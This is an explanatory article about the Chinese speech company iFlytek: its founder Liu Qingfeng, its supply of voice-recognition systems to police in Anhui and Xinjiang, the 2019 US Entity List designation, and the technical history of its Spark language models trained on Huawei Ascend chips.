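# iFlytek under Liu Qingfeng and its Spark language models

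## iFlytek before Spark: speech technology, state backing and US export restrictions, 1999–2022

Liu Qingfeng is the founder and chairman of iFlytek, a speech and artificial intelligence company in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province in eastern China. For most of its history, iFlytek sold software that turns speech into text and text into speech. Since May 2023 it has also built a family of language models called Spark (Xinghuo in Chinese). Spark attracts attention abroad mainly because iFlytek says it trains the models entirely on Chinese chips, while most of the world's leading models depend on chips designed in the United States.

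iFlytek's *2025年年度报告* (2026), the annual report for 2025, claims that Spark is the only general-purpose model among China's "mainstream" models to have been trained entirely on domestic computing. The company defines a "mainstream" model as one in the top ten by app downloads or by share of the public tender market. The claim therefore does not rule out rival models that were trained on Chinese chips but have no popular app and few contracts.

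A language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and its behaviour depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers of which a large model has billions. During training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and a procedure corrects the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user. Both need AI chips, processors that do vast numbers of simple multiplications at once. Inference can run on a handful of chips, but training can occupy thousands for weeks. It is the harder test of a new supplier because the chips must constantly exchange results, so slow connections or immature software leave much of the chips' capacity unused. Ascend is the line of AI chips from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, and iFlytek's main hardware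 for Spark. "Domestic computing" means AI chips and supporting software from Chinese suppliers.

iFlytek had more reason than most Chinese companies to switch. In October 2019 the US government restricted exports to it, on the ground that it was helping repression in Xinjiang, the region in China's far west that is home to the Uyghurs.

### From a university laboratory to the stock exchange

Liu was a doctoral student at the University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei, when he and colleagues from its speech research started the company in 1999. His doctorate is in signal and information processing. According to iFlytek, its president, Wu Xiaoru, also has a doctorate from the university, two of the vice-presidents have master's degrees from it, and a third joined the company on graduating there in 1999.

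At first, iFlytek supplied speech technology for other firms to build into their products. It later released consumer software, including a voice-and-text input app for phones in 2010. By 2017, the company claimed 890 million users, and Human Rights Watch's *China voice biometric collection threatens privacy* (2017) credited it with 80 percent of all the speech recognition technology produced in China. Schools became another large market. In July 2021, Liu launched a learning tablet called the T10 in Beijing (The Wire China, 2024).

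iFlytek listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange on 12 May 2008, selling 26.8 million new shares, a quarter of the enlarged company. State capital came in on a larger scale in April 2013, when China Mobile, the state-owned phone operator, and four individuals took new shares amounting to nearly a fifth of the enlarged total. By 2018 the government had named iFlytek one of its national AI "champions". The formal side of that status is a place for its developer platform in the first batch of what Beijing calls national open innovation platforms for AI. The company also hosts a national laboratory for cognitive intelligence and a national engineering centre for speech and language processing, and Liu directs the engineering centre.

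### Who owns iFlytek, and who runs it

China Mobile is iFlytek's largest shareholder, with 9.65 percent, according to *科大讯飞股份有限公司 2026 年半年度报告摘要* (2026), the summary of the company's interim report for the first half of 2026. Liu holds 5.34 percent directly and controls another 2.67 percent through Anhui Yanzhi, giving him about 8 percent of the votes. The university's asset-management company has 2.16 percent and the National AI Industry Investment Fund 0.80 percent. Including China Mobile, the state bodies among the ten largest shareholders hold 12.6 percent. These stakes are too small to describe iFlytek as either state-owned or under Liu's sole control.

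iFlytek reports that it has no controlling shareholder. China Mobile could outvote Liu, but Liu has held the chair since 2009, and he, Wu and three vice-presidents all sit on the board. Two China Mobile managers sit there too. The board had twelve members when Liu presided over its meeting of 27 July 2026, as iFlytek's *第七届董事会第五次会议决议公告* (2026), the notice of that meeting's decisions, records. Wu has the president's job. Liu is also the company's legal representative, chairs its medical subsidiary, and has a seat in China's national legislature.

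The state also supports iFlytek through grants and purchases of new shares. In 2025 the company booked 636 million yuan of government grants that its accounts class as non-recurring, against a net profit of 839 million yuan. Excluding all one-off items, the profit was 264 million yuan. In April 2026 it sold 90.2 million new shares to fourteen investors at 44.33 yuan each, raising just under 4 billion yuan for a Spark education model and related products, a computing platform and working capital. The National AI Industry Investment Fund bought about 850 million yuan of the shares. Another buyer was the second phase of the National Military-Civil Fusion Industry Investment Fund, a state fund named after the policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The purchase does not show that iFlytek works for the military, but it is unlikely to reassure those in Washington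 who already believed that it does.

### Voice patterns and the police

A voice pattern is a digital template of a person's voice, which automatic speaker recognition software compares with a recording or live call to identify the speaker. China's Ministry of Public Security began building a national voice pattern database in 2012 and chose Anhui, iFlytek's home province, as one of the pilots. Human Rights Watch found that police in Anhui had collected 70,000 voice patterns by 2015. Other police databases at the time were much larger, with more than a billion faces and the DNA of 40 million people.

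Police could require a voice sample from anyone suspected of breaking the law, even for a minor offence, and one Anhui police station reported recording migrant workers to understand "the actual situation regarding the migrant population". In Xinjiang, police bureaus bought voice collection systems in 2016 under an official notice that also covered facial images and DNA. Passport applicants there had to supply a voice sample.

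iFlytek's part in this comes largely from tender documents and from its own website. It was the designated supplier of the collection systems that the Xinjiang and Anhui police bought. It said it had helped the ministry build the national database, and that a laboratory it ran jointly with the ministry's forensics centre had "helped solve cases" in Anhui, Gansu, Tibet and Xinjiang. It advertised systems able to handle Tibetan and Uyghur. A patent application of August 2013 describes software for finding audio clips that recur across phone networks and the internet, and gives "monitoring public opinion" as one use. In 2014 Liu himself urged the authorities to speed up the voice database and to "employ big data in countering terrorism as soon as possible".

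The rights group also cites a February 2017 Chinese news report about a pilot surveillance system in Anhui, set up by iFlytek and an unnamed phone company, that monitored phone calls in real time. A woman in Huainan was on the phone with a fraudster who was talking her through a bank transfer. The system recognised the voice and alerted the police, who cut the call.

The evidence that iFlytek supplied the police, including the police in Xinjiang, is hard to dispute because so much of it comes from the company's own advertising. There is less evidence of how the police used the equipment. Human Rights Watch does not trace any particular detention in Xinjiang to a match by iFlytek's software. A speech recognition expert told the group that a live system of that period could search at most 50 phone lines at once for one target voice, far fewer than it would take to monitor a whole province.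 The group also could not establish how much data from iFlytek's consumer apps reached the ministry. The company's privacy statement promised confidentiality but allowed disclosure when government departments demanded it.

iFlytek did not answer the letter that Human Rights Watch sent it in August 2017. Two years later Reuters put questions to it for an investigation that the Taipei Times (2019) reprinted. The company declined to discuss its business with security agencies in Xinjiang or elsewhere, said that some of its cooperation "relates to security matters", and described itself as socially responsible. When the American radio presenter Steve Inskeep asked in 2024 whether the allegation of surveillance was true, an executive named Duan replied: "We think if American government says so, it's better to ask them." That interview, which Delaware Public Media (2024) carried, has Duan calling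 the US decision a mistake by "American friends". None of these replies denies the sales to the police.

### The Entity List

The US decision to add iFlytek to the Entity List took effect on 9 October 2019. Exporters need a licence to send US-controlled goods and technology to the foreign organisations on this Commerce Department list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 Chinese organisations. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, including a police college. The other eight were companies, including iFlytek, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and the face-recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

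The notice gives the same ground for all 28, that they "have been implicated in human rights violations and abuses" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, where the US government accuses China of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-tech surveillance. It accuses the police bodies of acting against US foreign policy interests and the companies of enabling such acts. The decision rests with a committee of members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury. The legal test is low, requiring only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an entity was involved. The notice does not set out those facts for any individual company, and Human Rights Watch provides more detail than the US government about what iFlytek is alleged to have done.

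The licence requirement covers every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to American goods, software and technology and to some products made elsewhere. It applies whether iFlytek is the buyer, the final user or an intermediary. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would review applications case by case for eight narrow product categories and for certain consumer and medical goods that protect against chemical or biological agents. For everything else, including advanced chips, it set a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse a licence unless the exporter persuades them otherwise. It also withdrew the exceptions that had let some shipments go without a licence.

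The notice restricts supplies to iFlytek. It does not stop Americans from buying the company's products or shares, or freeze its assets. Suppliers can still sell goods to the company if the regulations do not cover them, which makes a Chinese chip supplier possible.

An entry is also hard to remove or change, because that takes a unanimous committee vote, while adding a name takes only a majority. In June 2026 SpyLedger, an online tracker of surveillance companies, recorded the 2019 listing as the only US designation of iFlytek it could verify. It did not find the company on the Treasury's sanctions list, which does freeze assets, or on the Treasury's separate list of Chinese military-industrial companies, which restricts investment. iFlytek was also not on the Federal Communications Commission's list of telecoms equipment it considers a security risk.

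In its reports to shareholders, iFlytek presents the US measures as a challenge it has overcome. The 2025 annual report calls them "extreme pressure" and says that, in withstanding them, the company gradually made its core research and product development fully "independent and controllable" (自主可控), the standard Chinese phrase for technology that no foreign supplier can cut off. This account of the listing does not mention Xinjiang.

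### MIT withdraws

The listing also changed how American universities viewed iFlytek. In June 2018 Liu had signed a five-year research agreement with MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), which MIT News announced in *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek*. iFlytek was to help pay for three projects, on AI in healthcare, speech recognition and what the laboratory called "more human-like AI". Neither side disclosed the sum. In 2019 the laboratory told Reuters that it had considered the concerns about the work.

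Two days after the listing took effect, the law firm Hogan Lovells warned in *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019) that universities needed to consider the new restrictions as carefully as companies did. In November Michael Kratsios, the White House technology chief, travelled to Boston to argue against dealings with firms on the list. MIT ended its agreement with iFlytek in February 2020, The Washington Times (2020) reported, after a review under tighter rules for Chinese funding. Some students and staff had opposed the partnership. Maria Zuber, the university's vice-president for research, spoke of security threats "from China and other countries, and human rights issues". iFlytek did not reply to the newspaper.

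The Entity List controls exports, and accepting a company's research funding is not an export, so the listing alone did not oblige MIT to withdraw, and the university made its own decision. According to the McGovern Institute's *MIT response to Wall Street Journal opinion essay* (2021), MIT's procedure in December 2021 was to check first that a proposed project with Chinese funding complied with US law. Committees of senior administrators then weighed the risks to national security, economic competitiveness and human rights.

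The same newspaper article repeats a second charge, from a 2018 White House report, that iFlytek supports China's military modernisation. The main evidence it quotes is that iFlytek has its offices in a Hefei technology zone that the government designated as a base for military-civil fusion, one of at least 28 in the country. Many firms with no military business presumably have offices in such zones, so this accusation is much weaker than the one about the police.

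### October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on exports of the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100, to any buyer in China. The requirement also covered many such chips made abroad with American technology. Licence applications for exports to iFlytek already faced a presumption of denial, so the new rule affected the company mainly by restricting indirect supply. Chinese distributors and cloud providers that were on no US list could no longer freely import the chips and then supply iFlytek with them or with computing time on them.

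iFlytek's annual report says the United States has put the company on the Entity List "twice". SpyLedger found only the listing of 2019, and the company is probably counting the October 2022 rules as the second. Seven months after those rules came out, it launched Spark.

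## The first Spark models and the move to Huawei chips, 2023–2024

Spark was iFlytek's answer to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In December iFlytek started a project called "1+N" to build one general language model and specialised versions for fields such as schooling, medicine and cars. In February 2023 it told fund managers that the first products would appear on 6 May. It said it had more than 50 terabytes of text from the industries it served and its own data centre for training the model, but did not say whose chips the data centre contained.

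### Six versions, May 2023 to June 2024

The first version came out on the promised day. iFlytek's annual report for 2023, *2023 年年度报告* (2024), lists the seven abilities by which the company judged the model: text generation, language understanding, question answering, logical reasoning, mathematics, coding and multimodal work (handling images and sound as well as text). The company based the list on 48 kinds of task that it credits to ChatGPT's makers and on the needs of developers on its own platform. It used the same seven headings at later launches.

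When some early users asked Spark what it was, they got an answer about ChatGPT, and a rumour spread that Spark was just a shell around OpenAI's product. On 11 May iFlytek told investors that the training text mentioned ChatGPT so often that the model confused the two. This explanation is plausible, though the same confusion would arise if the training text included answers written by ChatGPT. iFlytek also argued that a shell could not respond faster than ChatGPT or beat it at text generation, question answering and mathematics, as it said Spark did. To support its claim that Spark was better, iFlytek cited a "scientific, systematic" evaluation but did not name the test.

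V1.5 followed on 9 June with better open-ended answers, longer conversations and a phone app. V2.0, released on 15 August, was better at coding and multimodal tasks. Yicai (2023), a Chinese business news service, reported that Spark then came in sizes of 13, 65 and 175 billion parameters. That month a research institute of Xinhua, the state news agency, ranked Spark first among Chinese models, and the Chinese edition of *MIT Technology Review* called it the "smartest" of them.

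On 24 October Liu presented V3.0 as stronger overall than ChatGPT. China Daily's *iFlytek unveils latest version of its large language model* (2023) shows that this claim rested on a report by the Guoyan Institute of Economic Research, which belongs to a research centre of China's cabinet. The annual report makes the more modest claim that V3.0 was ahead of GPT-3.5 in Chinese and level with it in English on the 48 tasks. GPT-3.5 powered the free version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-4, in March.

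iFlytek released V3.5 on 30 January 2024 and claimed that it surpassed GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's best model, in language understanding, mathematics and spoken interaction. The company put V3.5's coding at 96 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's level and its multimodal understanding at 91 percent of that of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that handles images. It did not specify its criteria, according to TechNode's *iFlytek claims the latest version of its AI model is as powerful as GPT-4 Turbo on certain metrics* (2024), and without them a figure like 96 percent means very little. iFlytek also released a 13-billion-parameter model that outside developers could download. In April, the company added the ability to work through long documents and recordings, according to its *Embracing the Future of Autonomous and Controllable Large Models* (2024).

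The last release of this period was V4.0, on 27 June 2024. Liu said that it outperformed GPT-4 Turbo in the first five of the seven abilities and ranked first in eight international benchmarks. *iFlytek unveils upgraded LLM that 'outperforms GPT-4 Turbo'* (Ma, 2024) does not name the benchmarks. The model still trailed in coding and multimodal work. Liu had promised the previous October that iFlytek would reach GPT-4's level by the middle of 2024, and by the company's scores it did. But OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-4o, in May. TechNode's *iFlytek chairman touts latest AI Spark 4.0 model* (2024) reports that Liu expected the release of GPT-5 to increase the gap once more, perhaps to over a year.

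All this was expensive for a company of iFlytek's size. In the first quarter of 2024, it spent about 300 million yuan more than in the same quarter of 2023 on developing and selling the models and replacing foreign technology (iFlytek, 2024).

### What outsiders and researchers found

Two research papers describe early Spark in more detail than the launch events did. *Generative Input* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a small Spark model for typing Chinese, with 2.6 billion parameters in 32 layers, or successive stages of processing. A larger model would have been too costly because iFlytek's keyboard software handles hundreds of millions of requests a day. Most people type Chinese in pinyin, its romanised spelling, and the software predicts which characters they mean. The small Spark first splits the keystrokes into syllables and then predicts the characters. Without the splitting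 step, its accuracy on sentences from the *People's Daily* fell from 88.1 to 82.1 percent.

On iFlytek's own test of messy typing, this model scored 84.6 percent and GPT-4 18.1 percent. iFlytek had trained its model on 12 million examples of the task and GPT-4 had no such training, so the scores do not measure general ability. Rewriting a message to make it wittier is a fairer comparison. On that task, human raters first gave Spark 4.25 out of 5, just below ChatGPT. After further training on the suggestions that real users had picked, Spark scored 4.52, above GPT-4's 4.35.

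The other paper, *SparkRA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), describes a research assistant. Its developers trained Spark further on scientific literature and connected it to a search system, so that it could survey a field, answer questions about a paper and help with academic writing. iFlytek built the service with the National Science Library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which opened it on 24 October 2023. By the end of July 2024 it had more than 50,000 registered users.

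An independent test produced much weaker results than iFlytek's launches suggested. In *Evaluation Report on Large Language Models Solving High School Mathematics Questions*, Zhu and Chen (2025) gave eight models questions from China's college entrance examinations of 2019 to 2023. Spark Lite, a lightweight version, got 10 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, the lowest score of the eight. It got 22.5 percent of the fill-in questions and 70 percent of the long questions right. There were 40 questions of each type, so its total was 41 out of 120, ahead only of a small model from Meta.

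This test has several weaknesses. No model scored above 20 percent on the multiple-choice questions, although random guessing would score 25 percent on questions with four options and one correct answer. The researchers marked these answers with automatic text matching, which may have rejected correct answers because of their format. Software also marked the long questions, and experts rechecked one in ten. Some of the study's tables contradict each other, and the study did not include V4.0. The test is still relevant because schools are among iFlytek's main customers and mathematics was one of the abilities in which Liu claimed to lead.

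### The Mao text

iFlytek's shares fell 10 percent on the day Liu launched V3.0, after photographs spread online of a text on one of its devices that criticised Mao Zedong. Liu told Chinese media that the text came from an outside supplier, which would mean that Spark did not write it. He said the company had removed the text and disciplined those responsible.

Investors had other reasons to sell. Four days earlier, the shares had dropped 5.1 percent after iFlytek reported an 82 percent fall in quarterly profit. Shi (2023), in *IFlytek's Shares Drop After AI Firm's Third-Quarter Profit Sinks*, attributes the fall in profit to spending on AI. On 24 October the shares closed at 46.7 yuan, 42 percent below their June peak, according to Jiemian's *iFlytek experiences significant stock loss despite good news*. The Mao text probably explains much of that day's fall, but the longer decline had begun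 months before.

The market's nervousness makes sense given the rules. A Chinese company needs government approval before it opens a chatbot to the public. Rules that took effect in August 2023 also require such services to uphold "core socialist values" and make the provider responsible for what they produce, so iFlytek could not escape liability by blaming a supplier. *iFlytek Releases Large AI Model to Public following Baidu and Douyin* (Li, TMTPost, 2023) reported that eight models from other developers went public in late August. Spark followed on 5 September. iFlytek had held its approval for only seven weeks, and it sells to schools, where a political mistake is especially damaging.

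### When training moved to Ascend

iFlytek's own statements suggest that Spark moved to Huawei's Ascend chips later and more gradually than some accounts claim, which have it already running on them in May 2023. JW Insights' Li reported in *Chinese AI tech giant iFlytek said Huawei's AI chip Ascend 910B reaches...* that iFlytek and Huawei had worked together on AI since early 2023 and that iFlytek was using the Ascend 910B by October. In August, according to Yicai, the two companies were still building their cluster for very large training runs. When it opened on 24 October, Li wrote that Spark would then start larger-scale training on it, with GPT-4 as the target. iFlytek says it mastered this kind of training between April and October 2023.

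The best evidence is iFlytek's description of V3.5 as the first model open to the general public that was trained on a fully domestic platform. Spark had been open to the public since September 2023, so if iFlytek had trained V2.0 or V3.0 entirely on Chinese chips, one of them would have been the first. By the company's own account, then, V3.5 was the earliest Spark model trained on a fully domestic platform. By June 2024 iFlytek was saying that it trained its models entirely on Huawei's platform.

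The typing paper of November 2023 also shows that iFlytek's research still used Nvidia chips. Ding and colleagues adapted their small Spark on eight Nvidia A100s, which took a week. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, after the United States had put iFlytek on the Entity List, so the company would have needed a licence to import the chips. The researchers, some of them at the University of Science and Technology of China, do not say in their description of the set-up who owned the machines. This was a small job, and it is not evidence of where iFlytek trained V3.0.

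### Why new chips need new software

The cluster that opened in October 2023 is called Feixing No. 1. iFlytek says the cluster has ten thousand AI chips and can train models with a trillion parameters. V3.5 had about a tenth as many. Huawei supplied the processors, the network and several dozen petabytes of storage. iFlytek rated the 910B level with the A100 on paper, but later reported that early training efficiency on the chip was well below the A100's.

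Much of the difficulty lies in the software. A model's calculations break down into operators, which are standard steps such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each operator needs a program written for the particular chip. The program divides the numbers into pieces that fit the chip's small, fast memory and keeps its arithmetic circuits busy. Programmers had been writing such code for Nvidia's chips since 2007, but Huawei's Ascend chips cannot run it, so engineers had to write or tune equivalents. A single slow operator can delay all the steps after it. iFlytek and Huawei assigned a joint team of several hundred people to the work. In April 2025, iFlytek (2025) still described software as the weak point of domestic computing.

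*Pangu Ultra* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu Team, describes training a 135-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend chips. Language models use an operation called attention to relate each token to others in the text. A table called a mask marks which tokens the model may compare, and it takes up a great deal of memory for long texts. Huawei used an operator for its own chips that performs attention without first building the whole table.

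The other problem is getting the chips to work together. No single chip can hold a large model, so engineers spread its layers across many chips, like stations on an assembly line. Some chips then wait while others finish. On Huawei's cluster, this waiting initially took up 30.45 percent of the time. The team reduced that to 6.8 percent by dividing the work into smaller portions and balancing it better. The finished system used just over half of the chips' theoretical capacity.

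An earlier Huawei project ran short of memory. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PanGu-Σ*, estimated that a trillion-parameter model needed more than 1,000 Ascend 910 chips, and they had 512. They moved the records used to adjust each parameter from the chips to the host computers' ordinary memory, but the link between host and chip then became the bottleneck. Because PanGu-Σ is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the system could move and update only the parameters in use at each step. With this and a simpler way of assigning tokens to parameters, training ran 6.3 times as fast as for a conventional mixture-of-experts model of the same size.

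Networks between machines matter for the same reason. In September 2023, a month before the cluster opened, iFlytek and Huawei began a joint project on data-centre networks for large models (iFlytek and Huawei, 2023).

### Was iFlytek the earliest, or the only one?

Huawei trained a large model on domestic chips before iFlytek did, contrary to the claim that iFlytek was first. Huawei published the PanGu-Σ paper in March 2023, two months before the first Spark and ten months before V3.5. The model had 1.085 trillion parameters and took about 100 days to train, so Huawei must have begun by around December 2022, the month iFlytek set up its own project.

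Pangu Ultra, from April 2025, shows that "only" is wrong. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens, forty times as many as PanGu-Σ, so it was not a small experiment.

iFlytek could fairly reply that Huawei makes the chips and knows them better than any customer, and that neither Pangu model was a chatbot for the general public. Huawei offered Pangu Ultra to its commercial customers. The claim that survives is the one iFlytek made for V3.5 in January 2024, that it was the first model open to the whole public after training on a fully domestic platform. The two Huawei papers do not contradict it. It is a respectable achievement, but a good deal less than being first to train a large model on Chinese chips.

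In April 2025 iFlytek changed its claim, calling its new Spark X1 the industry's only "deep reasoning" model trained entirely on domestic computing. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Even the new claim is doubtful, because Huawei reported that same month that reasoning tasks made up about six-sevenths of the material in the final stage of Pangu Ultra's training, and that the model was competitive with DeepSeek-R1, the best-known Chinese reasoning model of the time.

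## Reasoning models, larger models and open weights, 2025–2026

iFlytek released its first reasoning model, Spark X1, in January 2025 and an improved version in April. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning: the model writes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. One attempt at a hard mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens, so the chips spend much of a training run generating text. That put new demands on hardware that iFlytek had only recently learned to use.

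X1.5, released in November 2025, was a mixture-of-experts model, as were the later flagships. X2 followed in February 2026, and in June iFlytek added X2-VL, which handles images as well as text. X2.5 came out on 7 September. It focused on coding and agent work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, according to National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) in *讯飞星火X2.5正式发布，基于全国产算力完成全流程训练及推理* (2026). The model directory entry *Spark X2.5 293B* (LLM Reference, 2026) lists a context window of 256,000 tokens. X2.6, which Liu presented on 22 October, extended the window to a million tokens and divided work between a large model in iFlytek's data centres and a small one on the user's device.

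The X2.5 and X2.6 flagships are the same size and came out 45 days apart, so X2.6 is probably X2.5 with further training.

### The flagship

The mixture-of-experts design divides much of a model into parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component routes each token to a few of them. The X2.6 flagship has 293 billion parameters and uses 30 billion for each token. A token therefore needs about as much computation as it would in a 30-billion-parameter model that used all its parameters.

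The design does not save memory, because the next token may need different experts and all 293 billion parameters must therefore stay loaded. At two bytes each, they take up 586 gigabytes, so they have to be spread over several chips that constantly exchange data. The design reduces arithmetic but depends heavily on the chips' memory and connections, which is where iFlytek says Chinese chips hold it back.

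iFlytek claims that X2.6 is comparable to leading systems on several benchmarks. Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026) repeats this claim without naming the tests or the rival systems. Liu added that the model does better in real use, in schools, hospitals and courts, than its benchmark scores suggest. That may be true, but an outsider has no easy way to check it. LLM Reference had no benchmark comparisons for the X2.5 flagship when it listed the model. The company's claim is too vague to place either flagship among China's leading models.

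### Which weights are open

The flagship X2.6 model, which has 293 billion parameters, is probably not available for public download. Global Times gave the impression that it was by reporting that iFlytek had "released and open-sourced" X2.6 and then describing the flagship.

iFlytek released the weights of only the small X2.5 models. Its subsidiary Ciyuan Xinghuo published two, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, on 1 September. A week later, iFlytek put the flagship on its own platform as a paid service. LLM Reference lists the flagship as proprietary, with its weights "not released".

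The best evidence on X2.6 is SparkLLM's *Spark-X2.5* (2026), the code-hosting page of iFlytek's model team. In late November, the page confirmed only one X2.6 release, Spark-X2.6-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model with the same architecture as X2.5-4B and improved later-stage training. It listed no repository for the 293-billion-parameter model. A few entries had no description, so a flagship release cannot be ruled out, but iFlytek would surely have advertised a model of that size.

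The X2.5 small models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. iFlytek also published the base versions, which predict text but have not been trained to act as assistants. Outsiders can now test iFlytek's performance claims for these models directly, which they could not do with the early Spark. They still have to take the company's word for which chips it used in training, because this cannot be determined from the weights.

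### Inside X2.5-4B

The model card *Spark-X2.5*, published by XHToken, the account iFlytek uses to release weights, is the company's most detailed description of a recent Spark text model. The company trained the two small models on Huawei Ascend clusters, using about 20 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers, code and encyclopedias. In a separate stage, it trained them on hundreds of billions of tokens to handle texts of up to a million tokens.

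That is more text than Huawei used for Pangu Ultra, a far larger model. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, and by that measure X2.5-4B needed about one twenty-second as much as Pangu Ultra. The Spark model that outsiders can examine most closely is therefore weak evidence about training at the largest scale.

The million-token window depends on a change to the attention operation. Full attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, which for a million tokens means about 500 billion comparisons in each layer. Sliding-window attention compares each token only with its recent neighbours. If the sliding window held 4,000 tokens, the same text would need at most 4 billion comparisons per layer. X2.5-4B has one full-attention layer for every three sliding-window layers, so most layers need far less computation, while the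 remaining quarter can still connect distant parts of a document.

After the initial training, iFlytek trained the model on examples of good answers, then used reinforcement learning to produce several specialist models in fields such as reasoning, programming and tool use. It merged them into one model by a method it calls MOPD, probably short for multi-teacher on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answer, a teacher model calculates how likely each possible next token is at every step, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the answers are the student's own, the training covers situations that its mistakes lead to, which would be missing if it only copied finished answers.

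XHToken compares the result with several models, including two from Alibaba's Qwen family. One is the same size and the other has more than twice as many parameters.

| Test | What it measures | Spark-X2.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions | 65.1 | 50.3 | 66.1 |
| τ²-bench | Customer service with tools | 75.1 | 79.9 | 79.1 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 40.9 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
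| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 41.6 | 38.8 | 53.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder software repairs | 44.4 | 29.4 | 33.8 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 90.7 | 83.0 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | Following exact instructions | 75.0 | 59.2 | 64.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 67.4 | 67.2 | 77.2 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 56.3 | 57.0 | 63.0 |

Across all 21 tests, the Spark model beats the smaller Qwen on 19 and the larger one on 14. It loses to both on τ²-bench and AA-LCR. The loss on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, matters because long documents are the model's main selling point. A million-token window lets the model take in that much text but doesn't guarantee that it reasons well about it. The larger Qwen also leads clearly in science knowledge, where a model with more parameters has more room to store facts.

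iFlytek marks eight of the larger Qwen's results as taken from published sources, and Spark scores higher on four of those tests. The other thirteen results have no such mark, so iFlytek presumably ran Qwen itself, and Spark scores higher on ten of those tests. The two groups contain different tests, and iFlytek may be strongest on the newer ones, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the testing was unfair. But some of the Qwen results look odd. On BrowseComp, for example, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen scores well below the smaller one, which suggests that the set-up did not suit it.

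Spark X2.5-4B scores higher on SWE-Bench Pro (44.4) than on SWE-Bench Verified (41.6), even though Pro is meant to be harder. The other models with scores on both do worse on Pro, usually much worse. The smaller Spark drops from 28.3 to 10.4. iFlytek doesn't explain the result. It may have used different supporting software for the two tests, the training data may have resembled the Pro tasks more closely, or the table may contain an error. Until someone repeats the test, the 44.4 is a poor basis for calling the model better at coding than Qwen3.5-9B.

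*Spark X2.5 4B*, an early hands-on review by the software vendor MindStudio, reports gaps in the model's handling of languages, although iFlytek advertises support for more than 200.

### A year against three months

In 2025 Liu said that the efficiency of Huawei's Ascend 910B had risen from 20 percent of Nvidia's to nearly 80 percent. At the X2.6 launch in October 2026, however, he said that iFlytek had often taken a year to train a major version when others needed three months, according to Jiemian's *要“用得起”也要“用得好”，科大讯飞为行业重算AI“成本账* (2026). He said training was now four times as fast.

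The two statements are hard to reconcile. With equal numbers of chips, a job that takes three months on Nvidia hardware would take 15 months at 20 percent efficiency, a year at 25 percent and 3.75 months at 80 percent. Liu may have been describing the time before the 2025 improvement, or the 80 percent may have applied only to certain kinds of work. iFlytek may also have had fewer chips than its rivals, or lost months to failed runs. Liu said it took two or three training runs to solve the basic problems with X2.6.

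The Paper (澎湃新闻), in *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6及系列产品，推动全国产AI迈向规模化应用* (2026), reports a fourfold speed-up only for training on very long texts. The same speed-up across a whole year-long run would cut it to three months, matching the rivals in Liu's comparison. If training on very long texts filled half of the run, that half would shrink from six months to one and a half, and the whole run would take seven and a half months.

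The speed-up comes from the way iFlytek's system assigns chips according to each task's length. A training run for agent work mixes short tasks with very long ones, whose text can overflow the memory of a few chips. If every task got enough chips for the longest text, the short tasks would waste most of that capacity.

Such software improves a chip's performance without changing the hardware. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that Ascend chips were still a generation behind American ones, and that Huawei compensated with mathematics and by linking many chips together. The significance of iFlytek's 80 percent figure also depends on which Nvidia chip Liu meant. If he meant the A100, he was making the comparison with an old chip.

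Other organisations are now doing similar work. Global Times cites reports that a team led by a Shenzhen research institute used Huawei's newer Ascend 910C for the later stages of training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from one of iFlytek's best-known Chinese rivals. Because this was only part of the training, it does not refute iFlytek's claim to be alone among mainstream developers, but it does make iFlytek's engineering skills look less rare.

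### Keeping the model's working notes

Long tasks also run into memory limits. For each token, every attention layer computes two sets of numbers, a "key" and a "value", which the KV cache stores for use in processing later tokens. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step. If the cache still holds the keys and values for that history, the model only has to process what is new. If the cache ran out of room and dropped them, the chips must recompute them all.

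iFlytek spread the cache over four levels of storage, all on Chinese equipment, presumably from the chips' own fast memory down to larger and slower devices. Liu said that the hit rate, the share of requests for which the stored results were available, rose from 63 to 95.7 percent. Put that way it sounds like an improvement of about half. The misses are what cost money, though, and they fell from 37 percent to 4.3 percent, to less than an eighth of the earlier level.

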